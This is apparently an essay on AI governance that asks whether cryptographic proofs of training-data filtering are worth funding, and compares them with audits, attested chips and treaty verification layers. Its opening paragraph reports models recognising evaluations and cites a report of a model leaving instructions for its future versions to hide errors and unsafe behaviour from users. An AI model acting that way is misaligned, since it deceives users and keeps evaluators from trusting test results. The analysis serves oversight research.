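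Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Neither result shows a model hiding knowledge of virology, but if a model can tell when it is being tested, evaluators can't safely treat a low score as proof of ignorance.

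This worry is less serious for filtering than for most safety claims. Evaluators can test the model at the end of pretraining, before the later training that would probably teach it to behave differently on tests. They can also fine-tune it on correct answers about one group of viruses and then ask about another. If its answers about the second group improve sharply, it probably knew more than it had shown, though the improvement might only reflect practice with the format.

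Testers can only ask about dangers they have thought of. A filter that removes all virology papers also removes facts that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous, and no list of questions can confirm that those facts are gone. Evidence about the training data is therefore a useful addition to tests, particularly for open-weight models, which people will go on attacking for years. Its value is limited, though, because a filtered model may still relearn the subject quickly.

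Another reason to examine the data is that an auditor could find a broken filter before training begins, when fixing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most. A capability test takes place after training, when the developer has spent perhaps $100 million and has a strong incentive to dispute a bad result.

Tests do not make evidence about data unnecessary, but the claim that they make cryptographic proof unnecessary is much easier to defend. Most of the questions they leave open concern which documents the developer removed and whether the filter worked, and an auditor can usually investigate both. For a $100 million training run, rerunning the filter, repeating 1% of the training and performing a fine-tuning test would cost roughly $1.2–1.3 million in computing, compared with an estimated $9–24 million for sampled proofs that cover claims about data. The saving depends on finding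 an auditor whom the developer will allow to see its data and whom the verifier will believe.

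## For which uses would research on proofs pay off?

Research on proofs should be most useful where the two sides can't agree on an auditor. Its usefulness also depends on whether a rule, contract or lawsuit leads someone to ask for evidence about training data.

### A national regulator and a domestic developer

The regulator suspects that the developer exaggerates its filtering, and the developer worries that officials will leak its secrets. Neither usually distrusts the other very much, and the regulator can demand documents, send inspectors and fine a company that lies. Ansari considers physical inspection deployable now, and expects that companies trying to evade a rule will attack software, such as a chip's firmware, more than the chip's circuits. Existing defences can in principle handle software attacks.

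For domestic regulation, an attested filter run with occasional inspections would probably be enough. Ansari's list of the methods best suited to it includes attestation and the billing records cloud companies already keep, but not proofs of training.

Regulators also have little to enforce with a proof, because none of the audit and transparency laws discussed earlier requires a developer to remove hazardous text.

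Rules on computing power are the most likely to create demand for proofs of training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it relies on developers to report the figure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name such thresholds as the immediate use for their sampled proofs. If someone built proofs of training for that purpose, extending them to filtering would take much less work than starting from nothing.

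This demand could fade, though. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a model's abilities increasingly depend on how people run it, such as how long it reasons or which tools it can use. In one illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model did more computation while answering. Regulators may then shift their attention from training runs to the finished system.

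A regulator overseeing a foreign company has a harder job, because the company's home government might object to inspectors. But a European regulator could probably accept a signature from an American chip, so attestation seems a better first investment than proofs even in this case.

### An agreement between rival states

Rival states distrust each other far more. Each fears that the other will cheat and that inspectors will steal its models and data. Baker and colleagues assume that a government might coordinate its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers to deceive the verifier, so the verifier can't rely on the usual solution of trusting one of them.

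Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a verification method must exist before negotiations begin, or states won't have the option of an agreement that depends on it. They point to nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspections, and to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime.

Their examples support a somewhat weaker claim, that states can sign first and strengthen the checks later. A 1997 protocol allowed nuclear inspectors to take environmental samples, decades after the main treaty. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals required states to report from 1987 but had no procedure for dealing with violations until 1992. However, the biological convention shows that states may never strengthen the checks.

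#### The six-layer framework

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI agreement into four tasks:

- confirming that a state developed and used its declared models as it claims
- confirming that those models, data and code follow the rules
- confirming that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work
- confirming that there are no hidden data centres

A proof of filtering would help only with the first two tasks, and a state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. If proofs caught 99% of false claims about filtering but inspectors had a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would use a hidden data centre and face roughly a 30% chance of getting caught.

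To cover all four tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

1. *Security features in AI chips* sign records of the code and data that produced a model.
2. *Network taps* copy some of the data passing between chips, so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work.
3. *Analog sensors* measure things like power use to estimate how much computing the chips did, while separate trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work.
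4. *Whistleblower programmes* encourage staff to report violations.
5. *Interviews* look for inconsistencies in what staff tell the verifier.
6. *National intelligence* agencies look for evidence without the other state's help.

The first three layers also need other methods, such as tracking where chips go after they leave the factory, to rule out hidden data centres. These layers are the most technically demanding, and Baker and colleagues expect states could get round them until research makes substantial progress. The other three layers need less preparation, but their reliability is unclear.

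None of the six depends on zero-knowledge proofs. Baker and colleagues rely on protected areas in chips and on "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both states help to guard, to keep secrets safe. The verifier's tests run inside the cluster, which releases only a small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues also leave proofs off their main list of research priorities.

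Baker and colleagues wrote before the sampled-proof proposal. Proofs could arguably fill a gap in the second and third layers. A state would repeat the chosen work on its own machines and prove that the result matched the tap's record, instead of sending its weights and data to a shared cluster. This could be a major advantage if rival states can't agree on how to guard a cluster.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about doing without new technology. They argue that increased access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. Such access would require a lot of political will, but so would any agreement limiting how rivals develop AI.

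#### Is filtering a sensible subject for a treaty?

Baker and colleagues list hypothetical rules on training data, such as safety measures during development or limits on the use of weapons data in military models. Their framework is designed to detect work that takes thousands of chips several months, and they warn that it may not be able to show that all of a model's training data follows a rule.

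Verifying that a state had filtered its training data would require detecting very small amounts of computation. If flagged documents made up 0.01% of a corpus, training on them would take about 0.01% of the computation. In a run of 10 million chip-hours, that is 1,000 chip-hours, which one chip could complete in six weeks. A state could also comply fully and then restore the missing knowledge in secret, since fine-tuning a model with 405 billion parameters would cost only about $8,000 in computing on the earlier estimate. A treaty on filtering would therefore do little to stop a government from using AI in its own weapons programme.

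Proofs of data filtering make more sense if each state worries that the other's public models will help terrorists. But if a model's weights are open, the worried state can download it and test it. If the model is available only through a company's servers, the company might recognise the testers and give them answers from a safer model. That leaves a narrow use for proofs, on closed models that a rival offers to the public. The proof would also have to show that the answers come from the model trained on filtered data, or the company could still switch models.

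Proofs have the clearest advantage over other methods in a case where filtering itself is not especially useful. They would be better suited to a treaty on the size of training runs, because a large run is much harder to hide than a few thousand documents.

### People who download an open-weight model

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which have few other lasting safeguards. Those who might want a proof include companies that build products on a model, websites that host it and governments whose citizens can download it. They may know little about the developer, and a small or foreign developer may have no reputation to rely on.

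A proof has a practical advantage for models released for download, because the developer can produce it once and anyone can check it. Thousands of downloaders can't each send an auditor, but they all have the same file, so a single evaluator can test it for all of them and publish the results. Most downloaders couldn't safely run a fine-tuning test themselves, since it needs a dataset of hazardous text. They would have to trust the evaluator, but they would learn how much hazardous information the model can provide and how easily it can be fine-tuned to provide the rest, which a proof of filtering can't show.

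The proof would also apply to only one exact set of weights. People constantly modify open models and upload the results, and each new version would need its own proof. Ansari's hardware taxonomy cites a warning that people can strip or forge information about where an open model came from. Someone who added hazardous knowledge to a filtered model could upload it without a proof, and the missing proof would not deter a malicious user.

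The sampled-proof method would also not cover some of the most important models at first, because it starts with dense models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open-weight models that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention, are mixture-of-experts models. A developer of a smaller dense model could be a good first user, particularly if hosting websites displayed models with proofs more prominently.

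The laws discussed earlier create little demand for proofs of filtering, because many open-weight models fall outside them. For now, people who download these models would probably gain more from independent testing and a published account of the filter than from a proof.

### Copyright and privacy disputes

In a dispute over training data, an author suspects that a developer trained on their book, or a patient suspects that it trained on their medical record. The developer doesn't want to show its corpus to people who may be suing it or working for a competitor. The two sides distrust each other much as a regulator and a developer do, but the question is easier to answer. It is about particular documents, so nobody has to decide which texts belong to a subject like virology.

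A hash tree can show that a document is present, as described earlier. It can also help show that a document is absent, if the developer sorts the documents by hash before building the tree. Suppose the sorted hashes are 12, 31, 58 and 90, and the author's book has the hash 40. The developer shows that 31 and 58 are next to each other in the tree, so 40 can't be between them. Someone must also confirm that the whole list is in order, by inspection or a proof, because otherwise the developer could have put 40 somewhere else.

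Each answer would need only about sixty hashes for a corpus of a billion documents. The method finds only exact copies, so it would miss a copy of a book with a different title page. Detecting near-copies requires a program that compares texts, and the developer would need a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the program on the whole corpus. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed ZkAudit partly for such copyright checks.

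A court may also be able to order a developer to let experts inspect its corpus if they promise to keep it secret. Such an inspection is slow and expensive, but it gives the claimant much of what a proof would. Proofs would be more useful for routine requests, such as thousands of people asking whether a company trained on their records.

None of this involves removing hazardous text, but a system that can prove the result of a copyright check on a committed corpus could prove the result of a hazard classifier in the same way. Rights holders and AI companies have money at stake, so they may pay for this research themselves. Funders concerned with AI governance could then wait for the general tools and pay only to adapt them, though they would risk the commercial interest never appearing.

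### What research agendas put first

Ansari's hardware taxonomy comes closest to endorsing proofs. It identifies four kinds of mechanism for near-term research investment: on-chip counters that measure how much computing a chip does, proofs of training, FlexHEG devices and hardware-enforced licences. Ansari also considers proofs of training a core method for a multilateral treaty.

Ansari uses "proof of training" mostly to mean repeating parts of a run from saved weights, which doesn't require zero-knowledge cryptography. Ansari cites earlier work by Shavit, who judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggested a jointly trusted cluster instead. A funder could therefore follow Ansari's advice closely without funding any zero-knowledge proofs.

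Ansari's later taxonomy, published in September 2026, covers 20 ways to govern models while people are using them. Fifteen already have some basis in commercial products. Ansari rates zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as "requires R&D", which means they would take roughly five to ten years, and none of the three companies Ansari examined most closely (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) offers them. Attested answers would take two to three years. Developers can already report the results of capability evaluations, though outsiders may not be able to verify the reports.

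An estimate of five to ten years may be too pessimistic for proofs of answers, given the speeds that the proof company Attestable reports. Ansari also finds that none of the 20 methods is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

Proofs of training or filtering were not among the ten items that AI security experts rated most important in the survey by Gekker and colleagues. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first, followed by better sharing of information about incidents. Confidential computing came fourth and audit protocols seventh. Participants rated a shared collection of security resources and standards for testing defences against skilled attackers as the most cost-effective items.

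This is only weak evidence against proofs, because the survey covered protecting AI systems from attack, not checking what developers claim. The paper also discloses that some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and security tests.

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 list of work that has to start early includes FlexHEG devices, trusted data centres, tracking of chips and their supply chain, chips that can only run finished models, and better protection for model weights. It doesn't include cryptographic proofs, but at the time the only available proofs of training covered small models or single steps.

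#### Funding so far

Baker and colleagues report two sums for related research, both for hardware. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy announced an expected $2–10 million for hardware-based mechanisms in 2025, not all of it for verification. Baker and colleagues found that little or no work was being done on most of the problems on their list as of early 2025. They suggested government AI security institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency, as possible funders.

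Going by these figures, a grant of a few million dollars would have been a large share of the known funding for AI verification, so money spent on proofs could easily have displaced something else. The figures are more than a year old, though, and are a poor guide to current spending on cryptography, some of which comes from the cryptocurrency industry.

### Does slow research have to start early?

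Governments sometimes agree to rules quickly after a shock. Baker and colleagues mention the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggest that an AI-assisted attack could have a similar effect. Diplomats would then have to choose from existing methods. If proofs won't be ready until the 2030s even if research is funded now, waiting for a treaty to create demand could mean missing the opportunity.

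Governments can require changes to AI chips fairly easily while a few companies make nearly all of them, but Ansari estimates that this opportunity could end between about 2032 and 2036. Proofs rely less on chip makers' cooperation, so they could serve as a backup if plans to change the chips fail. They aren't a complete substitute, because the sampled-proof design still needs an outside record of network traffic.

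Another argument for technical methods is that AI companies may come to need fewer people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large violation would be hard to keep secret. If AI systems take over more of the work, fewer employees will know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues expect this to weaken whistleblower programmes and interviews.

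Starting early is also risky because the first sampled proofs would leave out several common kinds of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reasonably argue that dense pretraining is the right place to start because any later model depends on pretraining, but a team could spend three years building a system for a kind of training that leading developers no longer use.

AI auditors could also surpass proofs. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a developer's data inside a trusted cluster, report whether the data followed the rule, and then have its memory wiped. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar idea. Unlike a proof about a fixed classifier, an AI auditor could read the documents that the filter missed and judge how well the filter worked.

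Both sides would have to trust the AI system and the machines it ran on, which would be hard for rival states. Baker and colleagues were unsure when such systems would be capable and reliable enough. But if they become good enough in the next few years, they would probably replace proofs of filtering for most purposes short of a treaty.

The lead-time argument is therefore a good reason to start some research now, but not to pay for a whole programme at once. Ansari similarly advises governments to fund research on immature methods and avoid passing laws that assume those methods already work.

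### A small decision example

A rough way to value a research programme on proofs is to multiply three numbers and compare the result with the cost:

value = (chance that a rule needs such checks) × (chance that cheaper methods fail there) × (benefit if proofs fill the gap)

Suppose the programme costs $30 million, more than twice the upper end of the two hardware sums combined, and making an otherwise unenforceable rule work is worth $1 billion. All the inputs below are guesses. The first set is for someone who expects mostly domestic regulation, and the second for someone who expects an agreement between rivals that covers training data.

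| | Mostly domestic rules | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rule needs such checks | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that cheaper methods fail | 10% | 50% |
| Benefit if proofs fill the gap | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected benefit | $5 million | $75 million |
| Cost | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net value | −$25 million | +$45 million |

The answer changes sign even though the benefit and cost stay the same. The programme breaks even when the product of the two chances is 3%. Most of the difference comes from the chance that cheaper methods fail, which is five times as high in the second column. People who disagree about proofs may therefore mainly disagree about how far rival states will accept inspectors and each other's chips.

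The calculation also assumes that the research succeeds. If there is only a one-in-three chance that proofs work, are ready in time and suit the training methods then in use, the expected benefit in the second column falls to $25 million and the programme loses $5 million on average.

A funder can lower the expected cost by paying in stages. Suppose the first $3 million goes to the riskiest technical problem, proving a training step in the chips' own rounded arithmetic, which has a 50% chance of success. The funder spends the other $27 million only if this works, and the rest of the programme then has a two-in-three chance of success. The overall chance of success is still one in three, and the expected benefit is still $25 million. But the expected cost falls to $3 million plus half of $27 million, or $16.5 million, which makes the programme worth funding, with an expected net benefit of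 $8.5 million. With the inputs for domestic rules, even the first stage isn't worth funding.

The staged programme of research on proofs returns about $1.50 for each dollar spent. If better audits or hazard classifiers returned $2, the funder should pay for those first. They may well return that much, because they would also address missed documents and later training. The false claims that proofs address probably account for a small share of the risk under today's voluntary statements.

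The example uses the same benefit for every rule, but a treaty on filtering would probably be worth less than one on the size of training runs, because a state can easily undo filtering. An argument for proof research based on the second column should arguably rely mainly on compute limits and treat filtering as an additional benefit.

### Work that is useful even if full proofs fail

Some of the preparation for proofs would be just as useful for audits and attested hardware, so a funder can support it without deciding whether proofs will work.

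*Dataset commitments* come first because they take almost no extra work and nobody can add them reliably after the training run. They help auditors who repeat part of the run, claimants in copyright disputes and anyone who wants to build a proof.

A standard would have to settle details such as how to split web pages into documents and how to add the secret random numbers that keep texts hidden. It should also address the choice of hash function. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Poseidon, a hash function that suits proofs, for the fingerprints made during training, and the more common SHA-256 for network traffic. A developer could publish two roots for its dataset, one made with each hash function, which would limit the computation needed for later proofs without inconveniencing auditors.

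*Standard logs* would record what someone needs to repeat a training or filtering run. For training, they would include the order of the data, random seeds, number formats, software settings and fingerprints of the saved weights. For filtering, they would include the classifier's version and threshold, and the number of documents it removed. At present, each auditor would probably have to work out what they need separately for every company.

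Good records would also let people check old models with new methods. Baker and colleagues suggest storing code and data securely until better tests exist, which might deter a developer even if today's tests are easy to fool. This makes developing proofs somewhat less urgent. But sampled proofs also need fingerprints of the intermediate calculations and a record of network traffic, and a developer can't record the traffic after the run has ended.

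Sampled proofs need *deterministic training*, which means training that can be repeated exactly. It would also make audits stricter and hardware faults easier to find, but audits can work with approximate matches, so the extra cost is harder to justify for them. Research to make deterministic training cheaper seems worth funding now, but requiring it of every developer would be premature.

*Network taps* would serve both sampled proofs and the second layer of Baker and colleagues' framework, as would tests that detect disguised data. An auditor could compare the frequency of words or symbols with that of ordinary text, trace a random sample of documents to their sources, or have another model look for passages that make no sense. Proofs would need such tests as much as audits would. Better hazard classifiers would improve every method, including filtering that nobody checks.

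Other work would have little value for AI governance unless full proofs succeed. This includes proving backpropagation in 16-bit arithmetic, building proof software for each type of chip, and fingerprinting the intermediate values in every layer at every step. These are also the most expensive and specialised parts of the programme, so it makes sense to fund them in stages.

The small proof suggested earlier, that a classifier ran on a sample of documents, falls somewhere between the two groups. It would be useful even if nobody ever proved a full training run. Funders could also use it to learn whether any regulator, customer or hosting website wants such evidence, well before paying for the harder research.
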